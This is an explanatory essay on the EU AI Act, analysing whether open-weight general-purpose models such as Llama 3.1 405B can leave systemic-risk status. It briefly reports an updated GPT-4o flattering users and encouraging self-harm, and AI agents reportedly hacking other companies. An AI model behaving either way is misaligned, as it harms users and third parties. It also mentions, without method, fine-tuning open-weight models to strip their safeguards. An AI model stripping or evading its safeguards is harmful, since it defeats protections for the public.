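# Can an AI model lose its systemic-risk status once its weights are public?

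## Systemic-risk status and the public release of model weights

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market has some basic duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law. The most capable models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the companies behind them must also look for and reduce serious dangers to the public for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies through its AI Office.

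A model can lose its systemic-risk status, which is the legal position of models in the stricter class. It is easy to see how this could happen to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can restrict it or switch it off. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and afterwards neither they nor the Commission can take back the copies.

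### Models, weights and two kinds of access

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out the interpretation of the law that the Commission intends to enforce. Their rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computing its training took, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

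A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets them during training by showing the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the usual two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Meta also built in its safety measures at this stage, including training the model to refuse harmful requests.

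Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model a new specialty or remove the refusals it was trained to give.

People can use a finished model in two ways. In the first, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and requests arrive through a website or from a program using an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. The server checks the account, often filters the request, computes an answer, and may filter that too before sending it back. In the second, the developer posts the weights online, and users copy them onto their own machines or rented cloud computers. The account check and filters then run only if the user installs them.

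An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. The term is therefore broader than "open-source". Under the Guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or requires extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users.

### What the provider loses on release

The Act places its duties on the provider, which Article 3 defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Offering a model through an API and uploading it for download both count as placing it on the market. According to the Guidelines, a company that uploads its weights to someone else's repository remains the provider, and the host does not become one. A provider that releases its weights therefore keeps its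 legal role but loses most of the practical control that goes with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these losses in detail.

Once users run their own copies of a model, the provider cannot see what they do with it. A company that runs an API can ask customers who they are and watch the traffic for signs of misuse, but it receives no traffic from these copies. It may still see how often people download the weights from a given site, but the count does not show how people use the model, and it misses copies that users share with each other. Outside researchers also lack this information, which makes it hard to weigh the harms of a released model against its benefits.

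Once a model's weights are public, its provider can no longer enforce filters or fixes. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, but users can leave it out. Safeguards inside the weights are only slightly harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so defenders can at best make the work burdensome. A provider that finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

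A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who alters a model. Under the Guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the altered version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this test for now. Most people who fine-tune a large open-weight model, including those who do so to strip its safeguards, will not become providers under it.

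The provider also can no longer cut off particular users. An API company can immediately end a customer's access if they break its usage policy. A licence on downloaded weights may contain the same prohibitions, but the provider would first have to discover the breach and identify the user, and even a successful lawsuit would not remove the user's copy of the weights.

Finally, a provider that releases a model's weights loses the power to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper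 and colleagues wrote. A provider can make a model considerably harder to get by no longer hosting it, but nobody can reliably disable the copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that released weights "cannot be recalled". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because release spreads risks irreversibly across borders.

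Safeguards can also fail when a model's weights are private. Users can trick models behind an API into harmful answers with cleverly worded requests, and some of the experiments in which fine-tuning broke a model's safeguards used fine-tuning services that companies offer for their closed models. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers can respond when such a weakness is found, while a provider that has published the weights mostly has to anticipate it before release. Publishing weights also has real benefits, because independent researchers can examine how a model works without needing the provider's permission. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made outside safety research possible on a system close to the most advanced of its day.

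### How a model comes to have the status

Systemic-risk status depends mainly on two definitions in Article 3. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model to their customers.

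Under the first definition, whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on how it compares with the most advanced models at a given time, so the level required changes as those models advance. The Commission says in the Guidelines that it does not take "high-impact capabilities" to mean a fixed level of capability and that it expects the level to change over time.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Because testing is slow and open to dispute, the article also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Developers can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed this threshold, which is a hundred times the one used to identify general-purpose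 models. The Commission concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy for capability. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when the state of the art requires it.

The Commission can also designate a particular model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must find, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the first group. It can therefore designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

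Article 51 classifies a model the same way whether users reach it through a server or download it, and an open licence does not reduce the duties of a provider whose model has systemic-risk status. Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from two documentation duties under Article 53, one towards the authorities and one towards companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that a properly open release already makes the model transparent, but transparency may do nothing to limit what people can use the model for. However, the documentation exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", and the Guidelines confirm that the same is true of the exception for representatives.

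### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how these rules meet a real release. Meta published it on 23 July 2024, nine days before the AI Act entered into force, under a licence of its own, an updated version of the Llama 3 Community License. The name refers to the model's 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to do it. The figure is easy to check. A common approximation for models of this design is six operations per weight per token, and

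6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is almost four times the threshold in Article 51. It is a lower bound for legal purposes because it covers only pre-training, and the Guidelines also count later fine-tuning and the production of non-public synthetic training data.

Meta released the model both with and without post-training, so anyone could download a version without the safety measures added at that stage, rather than having to remove them.

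At the time, the Llama team described the model as on a par with leading systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 on a variety of tasks, and "close to matching the state-of-the-art". "Close to matching" falls slightly short of "match or exceed", but the difference matters less because of the presumption. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta would have to show that the model was not among the most advanced.

That case would be much easier to make today. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to its page for *Llama 3.1-405B*, the model ranked second of the 67 that the group was tracking at the time of release. It now ranks 169th of 248, tied with three others, with a score of 128 against 173 for the best model. The gap is wider on some individual benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B gets 51% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the best model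 gets 97%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it gets 8% and the best model gets 93%.

A copy of Llama 3.1 405B saved in July 2024 can do exactly what it could do then, and the model has fallen in rank only because other developers have made progress. Its training compute is also fixed, so it will stay above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for as long as that threshold is unchanged. Compared with the frontier, however, it dropped out of the leading group long ago. The two measures agreed when Meta released the model and now give opposite results.

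Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for such models, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under those rules since August 2026. Article 52 sets out procedures for disputing systemic-risk status and requires the Commission to keep a public list of the models that have it. A bank under stricter supervision because of its size can sell businesses until it is small enough to leave, but Meta cannot shrink a model that other people have already downloaded. What would have to change for such a model to lose the status, and who could change it?

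## The legal routes out of systemic-risk status

A general-purpose model can leave systemic-risk status in three ways. Its provider can rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities when notifying the Commission of the model. If the Commission designated the model individually, the provider can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also raise the compute threshold, which would remove the presumption for every model below the new threshold. The same procedures apply whether or not a model's weights are public, but they do not work equally well in both cases.

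### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In its Guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider may therefore notify the Commission months before the model exists. The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate.

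The provider may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The obvious argument is that the model, despite the compute used to train it, is not among the most advanced and so lacks the high-impact capabilities on which systemic risk depends.

The provider has the burden of proof. The Commission wants benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data, the tools it will probably use and how much text it can take in at once. It then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider whose model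 is only slightly behind the leaders will probably lose.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft of the decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model has had the status since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the status ends when it informs the provider.

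Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble says early notification is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open-source, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. Early notification lets the AI Office talk to the provider while the weights are still private.

### Why safeguards are no ground for exit

A provider that accepts that its model is among the most capable cannot avoid systemic-risk status by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission says in the Guidelines that mitigations, whether in place or only planned, are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The Commission's answers to frequently asked questions say that a model with good mitigations still presents "(acceptable) systemic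 risk". A provider can contest the classification only if the model would present no such risk without mitigations.

A provider cannot end a model's systemic-risk status by adding good safeguards. The status obliges the provider to maintain those safeguards, so if they ended the status, the provider could then drop them. Open-weight models raise a more practical objection, since users can remove the safeguards themselves, but the rule also applies to a closed model whose filters work perfectly.

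It is less clear what counts as a mitigation. Suppose a developer removes texts on dangerous viruses from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. This is a safety measure, but it also affects what the model can do, and the Guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. A provider could reasonably present the missing knowledge as a characteristic of the model rather than a mitigation. The provider would still have to show that the model as a whole falls short of the most advanced models, or that its remaining capabilities carry no systemic risk. A lack of knowledge about one subject may not be enough to show either.

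### How the Commission can reopen an accepted rebuttal

An accepted rebuttal is provisional. Under the Guidelines, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, or if it emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reject the rebuttal, and the model regains systemic-risk status. Even if the acceptance stands, the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

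Public weights make this duty harder to fulfil, because a provider knows about its own further training of the model but may not know that someone else has found a way to get much better results from a downloaded copy. The Guidelines leave open whether such a discovery would change the "facts" behind the decision, and whether the provider has to watch for one. Progress by rival models is no reason to reopen the decision, because it only makes the model less capable by comparison.

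### Reassessment of a designation

If the Commission has designated a model by individual decision, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

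Requiring new reasons could hurt the provider of an old model. If the Commission designated a model today that others had overtaken a year ago, the provider could not rely on that year's progress and would need to point to something that happened after the designation.

When the Commission reassesses a model, it applies the same seven Annex XIII criteria it uses to designate models. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. Several criteria concern how the provider made the model, and these cannot change for copies already in circulation.

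| Criterion in Annex XIII | What can change once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters, which include the weights | Nothing, for the released version |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Further training by the provider adds data; nothing removes it |
| (c) Training compute | Further training by the provider adds compute; nothing removes it |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Modifiers can add a type of input, such as images; the thresholds change as the field advances |
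| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The model's rank falls as others improve; users can give it new tools and more autonomy |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The number of registered businesses can fall while others go on using downloaded copies |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | The number can fall to zero while people go on using downloaded copies |

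The two criteria about users suit hosted services much better than downloads. Annex XIII does not define "registered", but in ordinary usage a registered user has an account, and a person who runs a downloaded copy needs none. A provider could close its own chatbot and API and truthfully report that it had no registered users left, while companies continued to run the model on their own machines. Cloud companies may also have thousands of customers for a model they did not develop, and the annex does not specify whether those customers count. Criterion (f) presumes a high impact when a model "has been made available" to 10,000 registered business users. Read literally, this wording still covers a model whose user count has since fallen below that number.

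The provider's best evidence would therefore be a comparison with other models under criteria (d) and (e). A model's relative standing falls as other models improve, even if its provider does nothing. But criterion (e) also covers autonomy and access to tools, and for a downloaded model both depend partly on what users build around it. Benchmark scores from the year of release would be weak evidence if people have since learned to do more with the same weights.

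None of the seven criteria concerns whether the weights are public or how many copies exist. The Commission could add such a criterion, since Article 52(4) allows it to amend the annex by delegated act.

### The gap for models classified by presumption

Article 52(5) offers reassessment only for models that the Commission designated "pursuant to paragraph 4". A model that gained the status through its training compute was not designated that way. Its provider can submit a rebuttal "with its notification". Read literally, this means that a provider that notified in 2025, when its model was among the best, cannot come back in 2028 to show that the model is now far behind. The presumption will not lapse by itself either, because the model's training compute is fixed.

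Other passages support the literal reading. Recital 111 mentions reassessment only for designated models, and Recital 112 places the rebuttal "in the context of that notification". A provider also cannot start afresh by releasing an update, because the Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model. The gap also covers some designated models, because the Commission can designate a model under Article 52(1) if its provider fails to notify, and the Guidelines provide for reassessment only of designations under Article 52(4).

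Every six months, a provider whose model the Commission has examined individually can request a reassessment, while one whose model crossed a numerical threshold has only one chance to contest its status, possibly before training is complete. Someone who modifies an old model could be better off than the company that made it. If they change the model enough to become the provider of the new version, they must notify the Commission, and could attach a rebuttal comparing that version with the most advanced models at that time.

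The gap is arguably narrower than it looks. Under Article 51, a model has the status if it "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. A provider could therefore argue that its model loses the status once it has plainly fallen behind the most advanced models. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, which makes more sense if models can come off the list. But if the status ended automatically, each provider would decide for itself when its duties ended, whereas Article 52 gives that decision to the Commission.

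In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission cites the provider's right to good administration and says that it may consider new information submitted after the notification, "once it becomes available". This most naturally covers a provider that forecast its model's benchmark scores and now has the real ones, though the Commission mentions no time limit. It adds that a decision on a rebuttal may "outline conditions for potential future reassessment". When rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission could, for example, promise to reassess the model once a certain number of other models had overtaken it.

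That would help only a provider that had filed arguments against the status. If a provider notifies the Commission without contesting the status, the Commission has nothing to rule on and so makes no decision in which it could set conditions. A company that plans to publish its model's weights therefore has a reason to file a rebuttal even if it expects to lose.

Legal commentary offers little guidance on the gap. One law-firm summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), restates the rule that a provider can contest the presumption by arguing from its model's capabilities. The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues more broadly in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act makes systemic risk "a flexible yet uncertain legal category", a description that fits the exit rules well. The literal reading seems better,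 but the Commission has left itself room to depart from it, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

The gap would matter much less if the Commission regularly raised the threshold, which it "shall" amend when necessary under Article 51(3). Older models would then gradually drop below the threshold without their providers having to apply. The legislators may well have had this in mind when they limited reassessment to designated models.

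### Raising the threshold

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, and any change applies to all models at once. Providers can lobby for a change but have no formal part in making it. In principle, a model below the new threshold would keep its systemic-risk status if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. In practice, the Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or to meet the extra safety duties unless it has designated their model. Existing designations would stand because they do not depend on the threshold.

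The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify amending the threshold. These developments do not necessarily justify raising it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model at that level. But the Act is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, and as developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that fall short of that standard, which is a reason to raise it.

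A delegated act could also add new thresholds as well as change the existing one, and the European Commission has said it might do this. According to Recital 111, thresholds could take into account how a provider will place the model on the market and how many users it may affect. The Commission might cite this to justify a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. Opponents could reply that the only purpose given in Article 51(3) is to reflect the state of the art, and that a recital cannot widen the power the article grants.

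The Commission has been considering a revision of the threshold for well over a year. Its Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts on classifying models from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of their six reports deals with compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). In July 2025, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a new rebuttal mechanism, so they apparently considered the existing one insufficient.

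Progress since then has been slow. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). By then, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. If that many do, successful rebuttals are unlikely to remain the exception that Article 52(2) describes.

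The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the regulation responded to problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The regulation did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

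### Llama 3.1 405B and the August 2027 deadline

Because of its age, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a route out of systemic-risk status that a newer model would lack. Without that route, it would seem to be stuck in the gap, since it is well above the compute threshold but far behind the best current models.

The 2026 amendments kept the deadline of 2 August 2027 for older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and the August 2026 version of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still includes it. Notification is one of the duties under Article 52. The Commission expected some notifications within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but only for models due to reach the market after that date. If Meta has not yet notified the Commission of Llama 3.1 405B, it can apparently wait until 2 August 2027.

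The delay would help Meta, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Meta could file its rebuttal in June 2027 and have the Commission judge a model from July 2024 against models released almost three years later. If the Commission accepted the rebuttal before the August deadline, Meta would never have to meet the extra duties for this model.

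The evidence would be strong because the model has already fallen far behind on benchmarks. The Commission would consider the high training compute and might ask how the model performs with up-to-date tools. It could also object that falling behind is not one of a model's "specific characteristics", since the model has not changed. But that objection would be weak, because under the Commission's own Guidelines a provider can succeed by showing that its model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification. The Court of Justice could still take a stricter view.

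A provider that released an equally large model in September 2025 would have had to notify the Commission while that model was still among the best in the world, and a rebuttal would probably have failed. On the literal reading, the provider could not submit another rebuttal later, however far the model fell behind. The older of the two models would be free of the status only because its provider could notify later.

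Reassessment offers Meta much less. Meta can request it only after the Commission designates the model, and the Commission has announced no such designation. If Meta missed the 2027 deadline, the Commission could designate the model for failure to notify and impose a fine, and the Guidelines provide no reassessment in that case. If the Commission instead designated the model under Article 52(4), perhaps because of its reach, Meta could request a reassessment six months later. Meta could cite only reasons that arose after the designation, which would exclude most of the model's fall in the rankings.

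A higher threshold would be the simplest way for Meta to get the model out of systemic-risk status, because Meta would not have to submit any evidence about the model's capabilities. The threshold would have to be somewhat above the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for pre-training, and a tenfold increase to 10^26 would almost certainly be enough.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025. Its enforcement powers followed a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has 60 independent experts and had recently held its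 first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which providers have such models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

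Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed how far the Act applies in such cases. The investigation concerns what the companies' models did and may not clarify how a model loses systemic-risk status.

As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, subject to trade-secret protection. It had not announced any designation or reassessment either. Providers may have sent notifications and rebuttals that remain confidential. Without a list or a published decision, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has notified the Commission of Llama 3.1 405B, and other providers do not know how far behind the frontier a model must be for a rebuttal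 to succeed.

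## The view that public release should block exit

Some risks shrink when the company behind them takes action, and regulators can then relax their supervision. A provider that has published its model's weights cannot do much about the copies on other people's computers. One possible conclusion is that an open-weight model should never lose systemic-risk status. The argument has two premises:

1. The Commission should end a model's systemic-risk status only if the provider has reduced the risk at its source.
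2. The source of an open-weight model's risk is the downloaded copies, which the provider cannot alter, restrict or recall.

If both are true, the provider of an open-weight model can never show the kind of change that would justify exit, and the Commission should reject every request. The argument applies regardless of how dangerous the model is, so it covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now far behind the leading models, as much as a model released yesterday.

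### Who argues from irreversibility

Many authors agree that nobody can take back released weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button".

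*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines the irreversibility of release with the concern that later improvements can make a released model much more capable than it appeared in its developer's safety tests. If that happens often, a model may become more dangerous after its provider has lost control of it.

These authors mostly draw conclusions about the decision to release a model. They want developers to test models more rigorously beforehand or widen access in stages. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify which attackers they are considering before they evaluate an open-weight model. Few of these authors discuss legal status. Casper et al. explicitly leave governance out of their paper. Özcan et al. and Tse et al. describe some of the AI Act's duties for open-weight models, but not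 when those duties should end.

Tse and colleagues consider what should happen if a developer reclassifies a model after release. Their framework puts models in green, yellow and red zones, and a developer should suspend the release of a model in the red zone. If a model enters the red zone after its weights are public, they say others, such as hosting sites and the companies that build on the model, must take over the work of reducing the risk. This covers a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, whereas a provider seeking exit would claim that its model is less dangerous than first thought.

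*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) deals most directly with systemic-risk status. De Gregorio argues that the Act suits closed models better than open ones. He found that commitments on protecting unreleased weights and monitoring models in a draft of the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the Act, "do not address the risks once weights are released". But he does not conclude that the status should be permanent. He recommends adjusting the compute threshold's effects when evaluations show that a model has or lacks dangerous capabilities, so that the rules do not catch harmless models. That recommendation favours letting a model lose the status if the evidence supports it.

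These authors therefore do not go as far as arguing that a model's systemic-risk status should be permanent because its release is irreversible. That claim needs its own defence, and the best one available is a comparison with financial regulation.

### How GE Capital left special supervision

In June 2016, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) ended its designation of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. The Council is a group of US regulators that Congress set up in 2010. It can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's collapse could threaten the US financial system. It designated GE Capital in 2013, when the company was financing 57 million consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers in the United States.

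The Council examined three channels through which trouble at GE Capital could spread. The exposure channel covers losses to the company's lenders and others who have contracts with it. GE Capital was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States. This is short-term debt that companies usually replace with new debt as it falls due. Money market funds, which investors expect to keep their value, owned much of GE Capital's commercial paper. The Council feared that a default could cause investors to pull out of these funds, and that banks borrowing in the same market would then lose funding too.

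The asset liquidation channel covers companies that rely on short-term debt and may have to sell their assets in a hurry if lenders refuse to renew their loans. Large sales push down prices, which hurts other companies with similar assets. Finally, the critical function channel covers customers who would struggle to replace a service, such as the medium-sized businesses that borrowed from GE Capital.

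GE announced in April 2015 that it would dispose of most of GE Capital. Between the end of 2012 and the Council's decision, GE Capital reduced its assets by about $272 billion. The largest transaction was the separation of Synchrony Financial, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets.

| Measure | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted for deals up to April 2016 | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
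| Commercial paper outstanding | $43 billion | $5 billion | Exposure |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | Asset liquidation |
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | Asset liquidation |
| Loans and leases to customers | $277 billion | $72 billion | Asset liquidation |
| Loans to US consumers | $50 billion | None | Critical function |

By the end of 2015, no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper. The company asked the Council to lift the designation in March 2016, and the Council agreed three months later. According to *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*, the vote was unanimous, and Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said it proved that designation was "a two-way process". The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) told clients that designation did not inevitably mean permanent systemic regulation.

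Supporters of a bar on exit can argue that GE Capital earned its exit. It sold businesses, repaid debt and stopped lending to American consumers, and each step reduced the damage its failure could do. The provider of an open-weight model can take no equivalent step. Even if it closed its chatbot, deleted its copy of the weights and went out of business, everyone who had downloaded the model could go on using it.

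### Selling an asset and copying a model

The comparison is imperfect because most of what GE Capital gave up still existed. Synchrony kept lending under new shareholders. Goldman Sachs Bank USA took over the last of GE Capital's US deposits. GE assumed or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt, so creditors who had relied on GE Capital now relied on its parent.

Some of GE Capital's old connections to lenders also survived indirectly. It had been able to borrow from 54 financial institutions through agreed lines of credit. It replaced these with a single line from GE, which had its own lines with 44 institutions. The Council acknowledged that trouble at GE Capital could still indirectly strain those lenders. If a company can leave supervision after passing so much of its business to others, an AI provider might ask why it should remain responsible for a model that other people now run.

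One answer is that a sale takes the asset away from the seller. Once Synchrony was independent, GE Capital could no longer be forced to sell Synchrony's loans in a panic. But a provider that gives someone a copy of its weights still has the model, and so does everyone who downloaded it earlier. Even if the provider sold all its rights to the model and deleted its own copy, the copies others had already downloaded would remain.

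Distribution also has opposite effects in the two cases. The Council worried about one enormous company failing all at once, so dividing its assets among several owners reduced the danger. With a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack, each new copy may give another person that ability, and one person misusing one copy may be enough to cause harm.

Many of the new owners were also supervised. Goldman Sachs Bank USA was a regulated bank, and Synchrony had a bank of its own. GE Capital lost its group-wide US supervisor, but the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority continued to oversee its businesses outside the US, and Kansas continued to regulate its US insurance operations. People who download a model rarely come under comparable supervision, because few alter it enough to become providers under the AI Act.

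These differences show that a provider cannot do what GE Capital did. But US law designates a company, while the AI Act classifies a model. The Council considered what would happen if GE Capital failed, so the loans it had sold no longer counted. A downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B is still the same model, whoever runs it. Meta cannot shrink the model as GE shrank its finance arm, but that does not settle whether the model might become less of a risk for some other reason.

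### Risk can fall without the provider's help

The GE Capital decision counts against the premise that only the provider's own actions can justify exit. The Council explains that its annual reviews consider changes in a company's markets and elsewhere, as well as changes at the company itself. For example, GE Capital's holdings of corporate bonds and other domestic debt securities had barely fallen, from $24 billion to $23 billion, but the Council concluded that selling them quickly would do less harm than before because they had become smaller relative to their markets.

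A provider could similarly argue that its model has become less important as other models have improved. Article 52(5) of the AI Act would not rule this out, since it requires new reasons but does not require the provider to have brought them about.

Tse and colleagues also judge risk by more than what a model can do. They consider where people use it, who might misuse it and how well society can withstand the harm. On their account, a capability can be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. They apply this test at the time of release, but the same reasoning applies later. If companies that make DNA to order start screening every request for dangerous sequences, an old model that can help design a virus poses less danger, even though the downloaded copies haven't changed. The danger could also grow, for example if the companies stopped screening.

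A supporter of the bar could give up the first premise and say instead that the Commission should end the status only if the risk from the copies has fallen. This is much more plausible, but it no longer supports a bar. To reject every request in advance, the Commission would have to know that the risk from released copies will never fall far enough for any open-weight model, current or future. The fact that copies cannot be recalled does not prove this.

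The original premise also fits poorly with the Commission's treatment of closed models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exit, so the provider of a closed model cannot lose systemic-risk status by improving its filters either. It can switch the model off, after which nobody can use it unless someone has stolen the weights. A provider that publishes the weights gives up this option.

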